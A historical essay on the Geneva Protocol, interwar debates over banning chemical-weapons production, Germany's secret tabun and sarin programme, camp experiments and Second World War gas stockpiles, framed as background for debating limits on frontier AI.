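# Secret nerve agents and unused gas stockpiles in the Second World War, and what they imply for limits on frontier AI

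## What did the law on poison gas forbid in 1939, and what did it leave free?

By the last year of the First World War, poison gas was an ordinary weapon. Soldiers at the front faced it daily, and commanders could order its use without asking their governments. In the Second World War, the great powers again made large quantities of gas and trained troops to handle it. Germany also secretly produced tabun and sarin, the first nerve agents, which were far deadlier than earlier gases. Yet none of these powers used gas on a large scale against another's forces.

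The Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty on poison gas, forbade the use of gas in war but left states free to invent new gases, manufacture them and store them. The war therefore tested, on a very large scale, a rule that restricts a weapon's use but not its development. People who now argue over limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) also have to choose between restricting use and restricting development, and most of the limits they propose apply to development. How relevant the history of gas is to that argument depends on its details, starting with what "non-use" means.

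### What "non-use" means

The term means only that Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and their allies did not wage gas warfare against one another in the European theatres, and that the United States did not use gas against Japan. It does not cover the German gas chambers, in which the SS and its helpers murdered millions of prisoners, most of them Jews. It also excludes two known gas campaigns against opponents who could not retaliate with gas, Italy's in Ethiopia from 1935 and Japan's in China from 1937. Japan's war in China continued until 1945, so the common statement that nobody used gas on the battlefields of the Second World War is false.

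Most of the stockpiled gas was mustard gas, an oily liquid that blisters skin, eyes and lungs. Phosgene, also used in the First World War, attacks the lungs and had ordinary industrial uses too. Nerve agents, such as tabun and sarin, block an enzyme the nerves need, so breathing fails.

To fight with any of these agents, a state has to develop the agent and a weapon to carry it, produce both, store them, and finally use them. A rule can apply at any of these steps. A use limit covers only the last. A development limit, used broadly here, restricts research, building or production, either entirely or beyond a set level. Lawyers also distinguish the two. In *CBW and the Law of War* (1973), a study of chemical and biological warfare from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Anders Boserup treated bans on possession and bans on use as separate bodies of law with different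 legal problems, though both ultimately aim to prevent use. Almost thirty years after the war, Boserup found the law on producing and possessing chemical weapons "still at a rudimentary stage".

### How a ban on trade became a ban on use

The Protocol began as a proposed export control. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025), a working paper based on the archives of the League of Nations, traces its development almost day by day. Forty-four delegations met in Geneva in May 1925 to draft a convention on the arms trade. On 7 May Theodore Burton, the congressman who led the US delegation, proposed that states prohibit the export of gases intended for war. In the same speech, he acknowledged that someone would have to distinguish gases for war from gases for industry, and that an export ban would be unfair to countries that could not make their own.

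These two difficulties defeated the proposal to ban gas exports. The conference's lawyers considered it first. Under the draft convention, states could license the export of arms only if international law did not forbid their use, so the lawyers had to settle whether gas was already illegal. They could not agree that it was. The military committee, which took over in late May, concluded that an export ban would leave the industrial powers with gas and everyone else without it, and that in practice officials could not tell a chemical for war from one for industry or medicine. General de Marinis of Italy thought that states should first renounce gas warfare, and that a ban on trade mattered little by comparison.

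The committee recommended leaving the matter to a later conference. Switzerland objected to ending without an agreement, and on 5 June Burton proposed reusing a clause against the use of gas in war from a treaty that five powers had signed at a naval conference in Washington in 1922. The delegates in Geneva turned that clause into a separate protocol, added bacteriological warfare at Poland's request, and began signing on 17 June. The protocol outlasted the arms-trade convention they had come to negotiate, which never entered into force, according to *Geneva Protocol*, an overview by the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

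The Geneva Protocol is barely a page long. Its parties accept a ban on using "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and similar liquids, materials or devices in war, and they "agree to be bound as between themselves". It provides for no inspectors or penalties. Elihu Root, the American statesman who drafted the Washington clause, had relied on public opinion to punish violators, and told the Washington conference that this punishment would amount to national ruin.

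### Who owed what to whom in 1939

Zanders (2025), in a book chapter also titled *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, interprets the words "as between themselves" to mean that the Protocol was a contract among the states that joined. It therefore did not protect countries that had not joined, colonies, or insurgent groups. If one party broke the contract, the victim was free to respond with gas.

Many governments added fairly standard reservations when they ratified the Protocol. It would bind them only towards other parties, and would cease to bind them towards any state whose armed forces, or whose allies' armed forces, failed to respect it. For a state with such a reservation, the Protocol in effect banned only the first use of gas. Retaliation in kind remained legal, so a state that wanted to be able to retaliate had a lawful reason to keep gas. Read literally, the phrase about allies meant that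 a gas attack by one member of an enemy coalition released a state from its obligation to every other member.

France, the Soviet Union and Britain all ratified the Protocol with reservations. Germany ratified it in 1929 without one, according to the first volume of SIPRI's study of chemical and biological warfare, which suggests that the German government hoped the treaty would restrain potential enemies at a time when Germany could hardly have protected its own troops. The difference was slight in practice, because a party could treat the contract as broken whether or not it had made a reservation. At the outbreak of war, Hitler declared that Germany would observe the Protocol provided its enemies did.

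The United States and Japan had signed the Geneva Protocol but not ratified it, and Washington was still seeking ratification in 1972. The Protocol bound its parties only toward one another, so it did not apply between the United States and either Japan or Germany. The United States was therefore under no obligation from this treaty when it refrained from using gas in the Pacific.

### Why the law left preparation alone

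The negotiators of 1925 knew about the problem of factories and laboratories, which had been under debate for five years. In 1920 a League commission of serving officers had advised that limiting peacetime production would not restrict the use of gas in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. The French delegate René Viviani was more pessimistic that year. He concluded that states could not prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, and that stopping its manufacture would be even harder than stopping the manufacture of guns and ammunition.

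The experts at Washington went further in a memorandum of January 1922, which Zanders reproduces. They held that research into new gases could not be "prohibited, restricted, or supervised". Most of them thought it impracticable even to limit the quantities made, because several war gases had large and growing peacetime uses. They also argued that no nation could safely enter an agreement that an unscrupulous enemy might break on finding it unprepared. (This would now be called a fear of breakout, in which a state leaves or breaks a limit and gains the forbidden capability before the others can respond.) They concluded that gas should be lawful against armed forces and forbidden only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The US delegation overrode them, relying on a resolution from an advisory committee chosen to represent the American public, and Root wrote the clause that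 was later used at Geneva. The Washington treaty never took effect, because France would not accept its rules on submarines.

Some of this technical pessimism was convenient. The American, British and French experts, who knew gas best, were also the most emphatic that it was a weapon much like any other, and none of the former belligerents had stopped its own gas programme. At least one proposal was less defeatist. In 1921 Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's architects, asked for an appeal to scientists to publish their research on war gases in full. Cecil argued that if every country knew what the others knew, nobody could count on surprise, and using gas would become impractical and therefore unlikely. His proposal would have limited secrecy and left research free.

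The most serious attempt to ban preparation came at the League's disarmament conference, which ran from February 1932 to November 1934. A committee there stated in the League of Nations' *Report to the General Commission* (1932) that chemicals become weapons "only in virtue of the use that is made of them". The Soviet delegation dissented from this emphasis on use. It called legal prohibitions on use inadequate and secondary, and argued that the important thing was to stop preparations in peacetime.

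Experts from ten states then spent four weeks considering whether anyone could do that. Their answer, the League of Nations' *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (1932), is the period's fullest statement of the case against limiting development.

The experts separated substances with no known use outside war, such as mustard gas, from those that also had civilian uses. They thought a ban on making or holding the purely military ones was possible and would bring some security, since an aggressor would start with small quantities and need longer to reach full production. But any country with a developed chemical industry could make these substances quickly from ordinary commercial materials, and a list of forbidden substances would soon be out of date because chemists with no military purpose kept discovering new poisons. The experts judged a ban on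 substances with civilian uses impracticable. It would either cripple the industry or have no effect, since an army could requisition what it wanted from private firms.

The committee's experts judged factory inspection "conceivable in theory, but impossible in practice". They noted that some countries already supervised a few chemicals for tax purposes with reasonable success. But so many products could be turned into others that inspectors would have to watch practically the whole chemical industry in nearly all its operations. This would expose trade secrets and cause quarrels, and a determined state could still disguise its capacity. Nor could anyone prove hostile intent from the size of a country's output or stocks, which varied for innocent reasons. At best, inspection would delay gas warfare, since factories could convert as soon as fighting began.

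The committee insisted that research on masks, shelters and treatment must continue, because otherwise a violator would gain a decisive advantage. That research needed real poison, including for open-air trials. So even a strict ban on preparation would have left every army with people who understood gas and a small, lawful supply of it, though far less than an attack would have needed.

The right to retaliate, which made the Geneva Protocol acceptable to governments, was at odds with any rule against stockpiling. Large-scale manufacture of some gases takes time to start, so a country that obeyed a ban on preparation and began preparing its reply only after an attack would be at a disadvantage, at least at first. Foreseeing this, each country would be tempted to study and prepare in advance, and the ban would collapse. The committee thought this problem could be avoided on two conditions: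 no state could begin preparing reprisals until an international body had confirmed a breach, and other states would have to supply the victim with experts and materials to make up for lost time. It did not recommend giving up retaliation, because it feared that a state that felt safe from any reply in kind would be more tempted to attack.

Despite the report, some still thought a formal ban could be useful. A press account of January 1933, in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, quotes the London *Daily Telegraph*'s argument that a breach would justify reprisals. The British draft treaty of 1933, in the gas articles printed in the League of Nations' *Corrigendum to Document Conf. D.157* (1933), prohibited all preparation for chemical warfare "in time of peace as in time of war". It forbade states to make, trade or possess substances suited only to gas warfare, apart from declared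 quantities for protective tests and amounts for medical and laboratory work. Substances with civilian uses were illegal only if a state held them intending to use them as weapons. The draft also forbade training troops in gas warfare. Its ban on use went well beyond the Protocol by protecting every state, whether or not it was a party. The victim of an illegal attack kept a right to retaliate, on conditions to be settled later.

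The British draft had a single article on verification, the means of checking that others keep an agreement. A permanent commission would examine complaints. The draft provided for an international investigation if someone used gas, but its articles on preparation did not provide for routine factory inspections. The British had in effect accepted the experts' view of inspection while rejecting their doubts about the value of a ban.

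The gas articles were never tried, because they were part of a general disarmament treaty that was never agreed. The League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933) also set limits on soldiers, guns, tanks, warships and aircraft. It offered Germany and France 200,000 troops each at home, for example, and the main powers 500 military aeroplanes each. Agreement on gas therefore had to wait for agreement on almost everything else. Germany left the conference and the League in October 1933, and the conference petered out the following year without a convention. The technical objections might well have defeated the gas ban later, but the dispute over general rearmament ended the negotiations first. The draft's way of defining a chemical weapon by its purpose survived, and according to The Trench, Zanders's website, it is still central to the modern prohibitions,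 including the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

### The one limit on production

Between the wars, Germany, which later produced the nerve agents, was subject to a limit on developing gas. The Treaty of Versailles, the 1919 peace settlement, forbade it to manufacture or import chemical weapons and required it to disclose how it had made those of the First World War.

The Treaty of Versailles was weak on inspection. Britain proposed that the article on disclosure give the Allies the right to inspect every German plant that made the substances it covered. President Woodrow Wilson suspected that the Europeans wanted the secrets of the German chemical industry, then the strongest in the world, for commercial ends. France doubted that inspection would be effective anyway. The negotiators dropped the provision, and Zanders concludes that the Allies could never be certain they had learned all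 that Germany knew. That left the Inter-Allied Control Commission, which supervised German disarmament as a whole.

The ban still had an effect. According to SIPRI, the Allies had the weapons factories closed and the surplus stocks destroyed. The main wartime research institute had ended its gas work in 1919. Work on protective equipment remained lawful, though the small army could spare few people for it. Exploratory research picked up only after 1924, as the commission's powers declined. In 1926 the army opened a central gas laboratory at Spandau in Berlin, and a technical university in the city began making small amounts of agent to test masks and other defences. At about the same time the university began to look for new agents, so the exemption for protective work had become a route back to weapons research.

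The German army held its field trials abroad. It had been in secret contact with the Red Army since about 1922, and at the end of 1927 the two agreed on a joint testing site, code-named Tomka, at Shikhani near the Soviet town of Volsk. Trials began in the summer of 1928. About thirty Germans worked there with a somewhat larger Soviet staff. They mostly studied mustard gas, testing how it behaved in different weather, how it harmed the body, how to detect it and protect people against it, and what weapons might carry it. The Germans brought their own food and the building materials for their barracks, and most went home for the winter. One or two Soviet scientists worked with each German scientist, and the Soviet side received copies of all the German results. Germans who told outsiders about the project risked the death penalty.

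Testing at Tomka, in the Soviet Union, was getting fully under way in 1929, when Germany ratified the Geneva Protocol without reservation. The two were consistent, because the Protocol left testing free and the Germans who knew of the site saw it as a first step towards being able to retaliate. Tomka was meant to escape the Versailles system, whose Allied inspectors had no access to Soviet territory. The Soviet position was odder, because Soviet delegates in Geneva called for a ban on peacetime preparation in May 1932 while the Red Army was still hosting the project. The last Germans left in the spring of 1933, and Soviet work at the site continued.

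The effect of the Versailles ban is hard to separate from other causes. SIPRI credits the treaty and its inspectors with destroying the industrial and administrative base of the German gas effort, and judges that Germany could not seriously have considered starting a gas war until well after 1934. But it also stresses the lack of money and senior officers' lack of interest. As late as 1931, army planners considered advising that an offensive gas capability was not worth acquiring, even as a precaution. The ban held best while Germany had little interest in gas weapons, which is when a prohibition is easiest to keep.

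The Versailles ban failed once Germany had a government that wanted to rearm. The German army stepped up its gas programme after 1934, and in March 1935 Hitler openly repudiated the treaty's military clauses. Large-scale production began in 1938. By the outbreak of war Germany had some 12,000 tons of agent, excluding the weight of munitions, and four-fifths of it was mustard gas. Only a small part had been filled into weapons. Neither the production nor the storage breached the Geneva Protocol.

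## How did Germany develop and produce tabun and sarin in secret?

Most of the gas Germany held in 1939 was of types that armies had known since the First World War. A chemist outside the army discovered the nerve agents while looking for a way to kill aphids.

### From an insecticide to a military secret

In 1934 Gerhard Schrader began looking for new insecticides at a pest-control laboratory in Elberfeld, western Germany. He worked for IG Farben, the combine that dominated the country's chemical industry. He prepared many related compounds and first made tabun on 23 December 1936. It belonged to a group that SIPRI's history calls "exceedingly toxic to mammals", which made it unsuitable for farm use. According to BrainFacts' *Chemical Warfare's Attack on the Brain*, a drop of tabun left Schrader with trouble breathing and seeing that took weeks to clear.

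A 1935 decree required inventors to report anything of possible military significance to the Ministry of War, so a sample of tabun went to the gas section of the Army Weapons Office in May 1937. The section immediately saw tabun's value as a weapon, and the authorities made the patent applications secret. They could not keep the whole line of research secret, because ordinary patents in four countries covered an earlier insecticidal compound of Schrader's. The British patent was published in 1938.

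The army already had a large organisation that could work on the new substance. Its laboratory in the citadel at Spandau, in Berlin, employed about 450 people. It was called the Gas Protection Laboratory, although it also looked for new agents. A larger establishment, the Raubkammer proving ground near Munster in northern Germany, had an average staff of 500, which rose to 800 in 1944. Some university laboratories did parts of the tabun work, but the army's own establishments did most of it. In 1939 the army set up a pilot plant on the Munster training area, disguised it as a farm, and used its output for field trials.

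Schrader continued his research and discovered sarin in 1938. Its name is an acronym formed from the names of the main scientists involved, according to Oxford University Press's OUPblog. Army tests in Berlin found sarin about ten times as toxic as tabun.

By the outbreak of war, Germany had discovered two nerve agents without anyone having decided to look for them or use them. The decree of 1935 made the first steps almost automatic, because it turned a failed insecticide into an army project without requiring anyone to say why the army wanted it. This was the kind of discovery that had made the League of Nations' experts doubt the value of a list of forbidden substances. A ban based on purpose, like the one in the British draft treaty of 1933, would not have covered Schrader's search for insecticides either. It could have applied only from May 1937, when the army took over the substance,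 and by then the discovery was secret.

### A state factory run by a private company

On 7 September 1939, six days after the invasion of Poland, the Army High Command ordered three senior men at IG Farben to build a tabun factory. One of them, the chemist Otto Ambros, described the order after the war to the Nuremberg Military Tribunal, the American court that tried the company's directors. The idea of building the factory at Dyhernfurth came on 12 December. Dyhernfurth (now Brzeg Dolny, Poland) is on the Oder near Breslau (now Wrocław), an area that was then well inside Germany.

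This order to build a factory was the closest thing in this history to a decision that Germany should have nerve agents as a weapon. It did not conflict with Hitler's recent promise to observe the Geneva Protocol. The people who carried it out could regard the gas as a means of retaliation, a precaution, or a weapon to use first. They did not have to agree, since construction would have gone ahead in the same way in each case.

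The army hid its ownership of the plant behind a company called Montan. Montan had started in 1916 as a small firm dealing in mining rights, and the War Ministry bought it in 1934. Montan then acquired land and factories in trust for the army and leased them to subsidiaries of private chemical companies to run. This suited the companies, because the state supplied the capital and bore the risk. The factories appeared in Montan's accounts, so an outsider could not easily see that the state owned them. By 1942 Montan held 108 businesses with 180,000 employees.

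Anorgana, an IG Farben subsidiary managed by Ambros, operated the Dyhernfurth plant. The army and the company had equal numbers of seats on its supervising body. Ambros testified that his post as manager was honorary and that the tabun factory could not have made a profit, because the Reich was both its owner and its only customer. He also maintained, in the Nuernberg Military Tribunal's *Extract from the Testimony of Defendant Ambros*, that IG Farben had refused on principle to make poison gas in its own plants and that this had forced the state to build new ones.

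Ambros was a defendant, and some of this was self-serving. The point about ownership is accurate for Dyhernfurth, but IG Farben also had its own sites for producing older agents, at Ludwigshafen and Uerdingen. Figures in the records of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal attribute to the company more than 75 per cent of planned gas capacity in September 1939, and an estimated 90 per cent by December 1942. Ambros also told the tribunal that officials had merely consulted him as a chemist who knew the field. Yet from 1943 he sat on the special committee for chemical warfare agents, which he played down as one of hundreds of subcommittees. According to *Chemical Warfare Agents and Zyklon B*, a company history by his former employer, BASF, he had a leading role in the large-scale production of tabun and mustard gas.

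### What Dyhernfurth produced

The plant took about two and a half years to build. SIPRI dates the start of operations to April 1942, while German production figures begin in June. By 1944 the plant could make 1,000 tons of tabun a month. It also filled shells and bombs with the tabun, because the agent was too dangerous to send to the ordinary filling stations. Trains then carried the finished weapons to army and air force depots. The filling works had a nominal capacity of 770,000 light howitzer shells a month, or a smaller number of heavier shells or bombs.

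The League's experts were thinking of the gases they knew when they advised in 1932 that controls on peacetime production would gain little time. Germany had the strongest chemical industry in Europe, yet it took more than five years to go from discovering tabun to producing it on a large scale, and spent the last two and a half on a purpose-built factory. A ban on preparation might have delayed nerve agents for longer than the experts supposed, but only if someone outside Germany had known about them.

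German production lists give a total of 12,753 tons of tabun between June 1942 and January 1945, counting only the agent and not the weapons. That averages about 400 tons a month, well short of full capacity. Most other estimates are close. SIPRI estimates some 12,000 tons, and also quotes a British authority who put the amount filled into weapons at 12,000 to 15,000 tons and a French one who counted 13,500 tons in occupied Germany, excluding anything Soviet forces had captured. The exception is a Soviet appraisal, also in SIPRI, that put Germany's tabun reserve at 20,000 to 30,000 tons at the outbreak of war, when the only source was a pilot plant.

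A figure of 12,000 tons or a little more is therefore fairly reliable. That is less than a fifth of all the gas Germany made during the war, and most of the rest was older types.

In May 1943 the army proposed expanding tabun production, and Hitler and Ambros discussed the proposal at a conference. Ambros told the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that the expansion was to go ahead but that the plan was dropped a few months later. He did not explain why in that part of his testimony.

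### Why there was almost no sarin

Germany made about half a ton of sarin in the whole war, all of it in the pilot plant near Munster, though SIPRI notes that some authorities put the amount as high as 10 tons. Even 10 tons would have been less than a thousandth of the tabun output and far too little for a campaign. Popular accounts often credit Germany with thousands of tons of sarin. Pruitt (2017), in *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas During WWII*, an article for the History Channel's website, writes that Hitler "certainly had the opportunity to use sarin" and gives a figure of about 12,000 tons, which is the amount of tabun Germany made.

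Sources have confused tabun with sarin since 1945. British troops who reached Munster that April found bombs marked with three green rings and reported that the bombs had held sarin, which the Germans had destroyed shortly before. Three green rings stood for tabun. One version of BASF's *Chemical Warfare Agents and Zyklon B* still lists sarin among the products of Dyhernfurth. The other version is more accurate, but it says ambiguously that the sarin plants did not go into operation "until the end of the war".

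The main technical obstacle was corrosion. Every method the army's chemists tried included a stage that corroded ordinary equipment, so they had to build the pilot plants partly from costly special materials. It took until 1943 to find a process that looked suitable for a large factory. Germany had large stocks of the raw materials for sarin by the end of the war, so their supply was not what limited production.

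By then planners wanted a capacity of 40 tons a month at the pilot plant near Munster, 100 at a section of Dyhernfurth, and 500 at a large new factory at Falkenhagen, east of Berlin. Construction at Falkenhagen began in September 1943, and the planners expected production to start in mid-1945. They budgeted about 44 million reichsmarks for the factory, but by January 1944 the builders had spent 380,000, less than one per cent.

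The army's research department had begun building at Falkenhagen in 1938 to make a different product, N-Stoff, an incendiary that fascinated Hitler. The army handed the site to IG Farben in September 1943 because the sarin project was too big for its own researchers. By the end of March 1944 the state had spent more than 60 million reichsmarks on the N-Stoff plant, which had not yet produced anything and eventually made about 22 tons. In July 1944 SS officers arrived with written notice that Hitler had given the N-Stoff works to the Waffen-SS, the military branch of the SS, and that the agreements between the army and IG Farben were void. N-Stoff kept its priority even though the army, navy and air force had all rejected it by the autumn of 1944.

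SIPRI could not establish why the incendiary took precedence over sarin. The most likely reasons seem to be Hitler's enthusiasm for the incendiary and the rivalry between the army, IG Farben and the SS. This confusion over priorities contributed a good deal to the failure to produce sarin, as did problems with the chemistry. The project's records show no sign that a wish to hold back from a more terrible weapon contributed.

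In 1944, Richard Kuhn, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, discovered a third, related nerve agent, soman, while studying at the army's request how tabun and sarin acted on the body. Soman was more toxic than sarin, but the Germans discovered it too late to develop it as a weapon, and one of the materials needed to make it was scarce. Like tabun, it was a by-product of other research, in this case research that an army would have needed for defence as much as for attack.

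### Prisoners at the factory

Ambros told the court that he had proposed a welfare fund for Anorgana's employees because he feared some disaster in the production of tabun. But forced labourers from two subcamps of the Gross-Rosen concentration camp did much of the dangerous work at Dyhernfurth. According to *The Dyhernfurth Chemical Weapons Plant, Poland*, from the amateur history site WW2 Aerial Recon Studies, prisoners in the first camp filled bombs and shells with tabun, and a second, larger camp opened in 1943 to support the plant's expansion. The 45 Aid Society, which records the histories of child survivors who came to Britain after the war, lists Poles, Jews and Soviet prisoners of war among those held there.

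The prisoners worked with too little protection, and tabun severely damaged their health. Accidents were frequent, and some killed people, including German workers. One survivor, Tadeusz Karol, testified that he had to enter the filling station without protective equipment to check whether tabun had contaminated it. He collapsed, and an injection of atropine, a drug that counteracts nerve agents, saved his life.

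It is less certain that anyone also experimented on the prisoners at Dyhernfurth. The 45 Aid Society reports that this happened, and there were rumours of it among former prisoners, but the surviving sources confirm only emergency treatment after accidents, not planned experiments. Sending a man into a contaminated room without a mask, however, affects him much as an experiment would. The lack of documents is also weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because from the autumn of 1944 the army's agencies and the companies systematically destroyed their records on gas.

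### Experiments on people

The documented gas experiments on concentration camp prisoners all involved older agents, and they began within weeks of the outbreak of war. On 8 September 1939, retreating Polish troops blew up a bridge at Jasło and mistakenly used mines filled with mustard gas instead of ordinary explosive. The gas burned fourteen German soldiers, two of whom died. The army's medical academy and the SS then set out to test treatments. At the Sachsenhausen camp near Berlin, SS doctors put mustard gas on the arms of 31 prisoners in the last months of 1939. In a second series, they infected some of the wounds with bacteria to see whether the remedies would still work, but the remedies failed.

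Army doctors tested one of the same treatments that winter on 23 officer cadets. Military subjects were officially volunteers, though pressure from comrades and superiors probably played a part. Those in the army's gas experiments received between 5 and 100 reichsmarks. The two programmes were in contact, and the army's report on the cadets mentions a procedure used on "cases treated at Sachsenhausen". Wolfgang Wirth, the toxicologist who co-wrote the report, denied under questioning in 1947 that he knew of any camp experiments. In 1951, during a German prosecutor's investigation of one of the SS doctors, Wirth admitted that he had gone to Sachsenhausen on orders and seen the victims.

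At the Natzweiler camp in Alsace, August Hirt, an anatomist at the German university in Strasbourg, experimented on prisoners with mustard gas from November 1942 to test vitamins as a treatment. Three men died that December: Karl Kirn, Friedrich Karl Tries and Wilhelm Müssgen. Hirt's colleague Otto Bickenbach used a gas chamber in the same camp to test a drug against phosgene. In the summer of 1944 he exposed 40 prisoners, most of whom the SS had brought from the section for Roma and Sinti at Auschwitz. Four of them died in the last series, when the exposure was well above the lethal level: Zirko Rebstock, Adalbert Eckstein, Andreas Hodosy and Josef Reinhardt, all German Sinti. A former prisoner who worked in the barrack described an earlier series in 1943 with 50 to 60 deaths. His statements contradict one another, and historians still disagree about whether that series took place.

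The last known experiments took place at Neuengamme, near Hamburg, from December 1944. A scientist from the government institute for water and air quality wanted to prove a method of cleaning drinking water that an enemy had poisoned with gas, and about 150 prisoners had to drink the treated water. When the trials appeared to succeed, he and his colleagues proposed giving eight prisoners doses that might kill them, to find the lowest harmful dose. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, withdrew his permission on 16 February 1945, "in consideration of the current situation".

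Doctors and scientists outside the SS often initiated these projects because they wanted access to people they could injure. Guidelines from the German interior ministry had forbidden experiments without consent since 1931. Every one of these projects concerned treatment or protection, which the interwar drafts had exempted without addressing how a government might carry out such work.

### The Red Army arrives

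Dyhernfurth had seemed a safe place for a factory in 1939, but by January 1945 it was close to the front. The 45 Aid Society's *Dyhernfurth to Gross Rosen* records that on 24 January the SS sent 3,000 prisoners on a death march from there to Gross-Rosen. Poland's Institute of National Remembrance later opened an inquiry into killings and ill-treatment in Gross-Rosen's subcamps, including both camps at Dyhernfurth, and during their evacuation.

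The builders at Falkenhagen sent sixty freight cars of machinery to Bavaria on 10 February, as part of a larger evacuation by rail. One of the trains got no further than Prague. Soviet troops had occupied the site by 19 April at the latest, and the sarin factory they found there had never operated.

Soviet troops reached Dyhernfurth before the Germans had finished evacuating it, and the Germans had to fight their way back in. WW2 Aerial Recon Studies describes an operation in early February to destroy the tabun stores after Soviet troops had overrun the town. A post on an internet forum, *Question421*, gives more detail, though its source calls for some caution. In this account, a force of about battalion strength under Major General Max Sachsenheimer crossed the Oder on 5 February, seized the plant, and held off two small counter-attacks. It says the Germans destroyed papers and evidence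 of what had happened in the camp, and pumped tabun into the river. They withdrew across the Oder the same evening and left the plant itself to the Red Army.

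## How much gas did each side hold, and how ready were the Allies to use it?

The tabun from Dyhernfurth was a small part of the gas that armies had built up by 1945. Most of the rest was mustard gas. The United States had made more gas than any other country for which there is a reliable figure. The table, based mainly on SIPRI, gives the weight of agent alone, without shells or bombs. Some of the competing figures come from Schmidt's *Preparing for Poison Warfare* (2017), a history of the British programme, and from the Institute of Medicine's *Veterans at Risk* (1993), an American study of people exposed to mustard gas during the war.

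| Country | Agent made or held by the end of the war (tons) | Basis of the figure | Competing figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 135,000 | US Army's official historians | About 112,000 short tons of blistering agents alone (Institute of Medicine) |
| Germany | 70,000 | US Army intelligence | 62,000 (US Strategic Bombing Survey, perhaps from incomplete data); 250,000 (a Soviet commentary) |
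| Britain | 35,000 | SIPRI's estimate from post-war dumping | 54,761 produced (Schmidt) |
| Japan | 7,500 | US Army evaluation, 1946 | None given |
| Soviet Union | No firm figure | None | Only wartime German guesses |

Some of these totals are for gas produced and others are for gas in stock. The sources also mix long, short and metric tons, which differ by up to 12 per cent, so small discrepancies mean little.

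The British figure is the least direct because it is inferred from weapons dumped at sea. Britain dumped about 175,000 tons of chemical weapons between 1945 and 1948, some of them captured. SIPRI assumed that everything dumped from Scotland was British and everything dumped from Germany was German. Including a later batch, it arrived at 108,000 tons of British weapons, which would have contained about 35,000 tons of agent. Schmidt puts British wartime production at 40,719 tons of mustard gas and 14,042 tons of phosgene and tear gases combined. These figures are probably a better guide to what British factories made, since the dumped weapons were only what was left.

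The Soviet claim that Germany held 250,000 tons of agent looks far too high. US forces captured nearly 103,000 long tons of German chemical weapons. If agent made up about a third of that weight, as in SIPRI's estimate for Britain, the captured weapons contained some 34,000 tons of it. No full count exists for the other occupation zones, but a German total of 60,000 or 70,000 tons would allow for roughly as much agent there as in the American zone. A total of 250,000 tons would mean that the other zones had held about six times as much as the American one, or that the Germans had somehow disposed of the excess.

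Germany began the war well ahead, with about 12,000 tons of agent. In 1936, British plants could make 20 tons of mustard gas a week. At that rate, Britain's wartime output would have taken 39 years. In mid-1940 Britain had little more than 1,000 tons of mustard gas. Churchill put the stock at 1,485 long tons early in the war, and SIPRI would add about 500 tons for other agents.

The United States started with even less, holding 642 short tons of mustard gas in June 1940 and only 1,250 in May 1942. Even after doubling these figures to allow for other gases, as SIPRI suggests, nearly all the American gas dates from the last three years of the war. The Chemical Warfare Service, the branch of the US Army responsible for gas, grew from 803 enlisted men in 1939 to more than 61,000 by June 1943.

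### Why Germany's opening stock was not a first-strike force

Germany kept a substantial part of its agent in bulk storage, and the army could not use it until it was loaded into shells and bombs. Later in the war, shortages of shell casings and other parts greatly slowed the production of finished weapons. Germany's policy was to maintain a large manufacturing capacity that could reach full output at short notice, and over the whole war the factories ran at only 10 to 12 per cent of capacity.

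Even if all of it had been loaded into weapons in September 1939, Germany's stock would have been small for a gas war. SIPRI compares it with American plans for invading Kyushu, in southern Japan, in 1945. To be able to retaliate against Japanese gas attacks for sixty days, the planners set aside 23,500 tons of chemical weapons for aircraft and 8,500 tons of mortar and artillery ammunition. These 32,000 tons of weapons would have contained 10,000 to 15,000 tons of agent, about what Germany had at the outbreak of war.

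For first use, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that they would need four times as much, which works out at 40,000 to 60,000 tons of agent. Germany's whole opening stock was between a fifth and a third of that. The comparison is rough because assaulting a defended island differs from the fast campaigns Germany planned in 1939. But the Germans' own estimates also suggest that their stock was small. They expected 25,000 tons of mustard gas to last about five months of retaliation, so 12,000 tons would have lasted less than two and a half.

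The German army also lacked the protective equipment to start a gas war when it invaded Poland and France. According to SIPRI, Germany built its large stock because it overrated its enemies' interest in gas and believed that the Versailles restrictions had left its own weapons years behind, so that it had to make up in quantity what it lacked in quality. SIPRI judges that none of the main belligerents had enough for first use, except as a last resort, until 1941 or 1942.

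Tonnage is a poor measure of what a stock of gas could do, because a fairly small change in the weather, or difficult terrain, could mean that the same effect required ten or twenty times the weight of weapons.

### Plans to retaliate from Britain

In the autumn of 1940, when a German invasion still seemed possible, Britain had trained crews and a plan for retaliation, but little gas. Churchill wrote on 28 September, "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply". The RAF's planners responded on 8 October with *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940), a secret Air Staff paper for the Chiefs of Staff.

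If the Germans used gas during an invasion, British aircraft would attack the troops on the landing beaches and the ports and airfields that supplied them. The Air Staff thought it would then be unjustified to use Britain's "limited gas resources" on German civilians. If the Germans gassed British civilians without invading, the RAF would attack German cities with a bomb load of about a quarter gas and the rest high explosive and incendiaries.

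The plan to use gas against an invasion was more developed than the plan to use it on cities. The weapons were already at the airfields, and crews could load gas bombs onto ordinary racks almost at once. Preparing aircraft to spray gas would have taken about 12 hours, which the Air Staff attributed to the policy of using gas only in retaliation. The Air Staff told the Chiefs of Staff that no detailed plan for attacking cities was possible in advance.

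American forces in Britain depended on British gas for most of their first year there. Washington did not authorise even token shipments until January 1943. Kleber and Birdsell (1966) conclude in *The Chemical Warfare Service*, the US Army's official history of its gas troops overseas, that the swift retaliation President Roosevelt threatened in 1942 would have been impossible at the time.

Stocks then grew quickly. By the end of 1943 American depots in Britain held 205,485 filled 100-pound gas bombs. With British help, the air forces also set up two forward storage sites, at Barnham in Suffolk and Melchbourne Park near Kettering, with tanks for 3,000 tons of agent. Their planners had originally estimated they would need 34,000 tons in bulk.

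The Allies planned to answer any German gas attack on the Normandy landings in June 1944 with two raids of 400 bombers each within 48 hours. In May, the American command sent gas bombs to the operating airfields so that a retaliatory strike could start within 24 hours.

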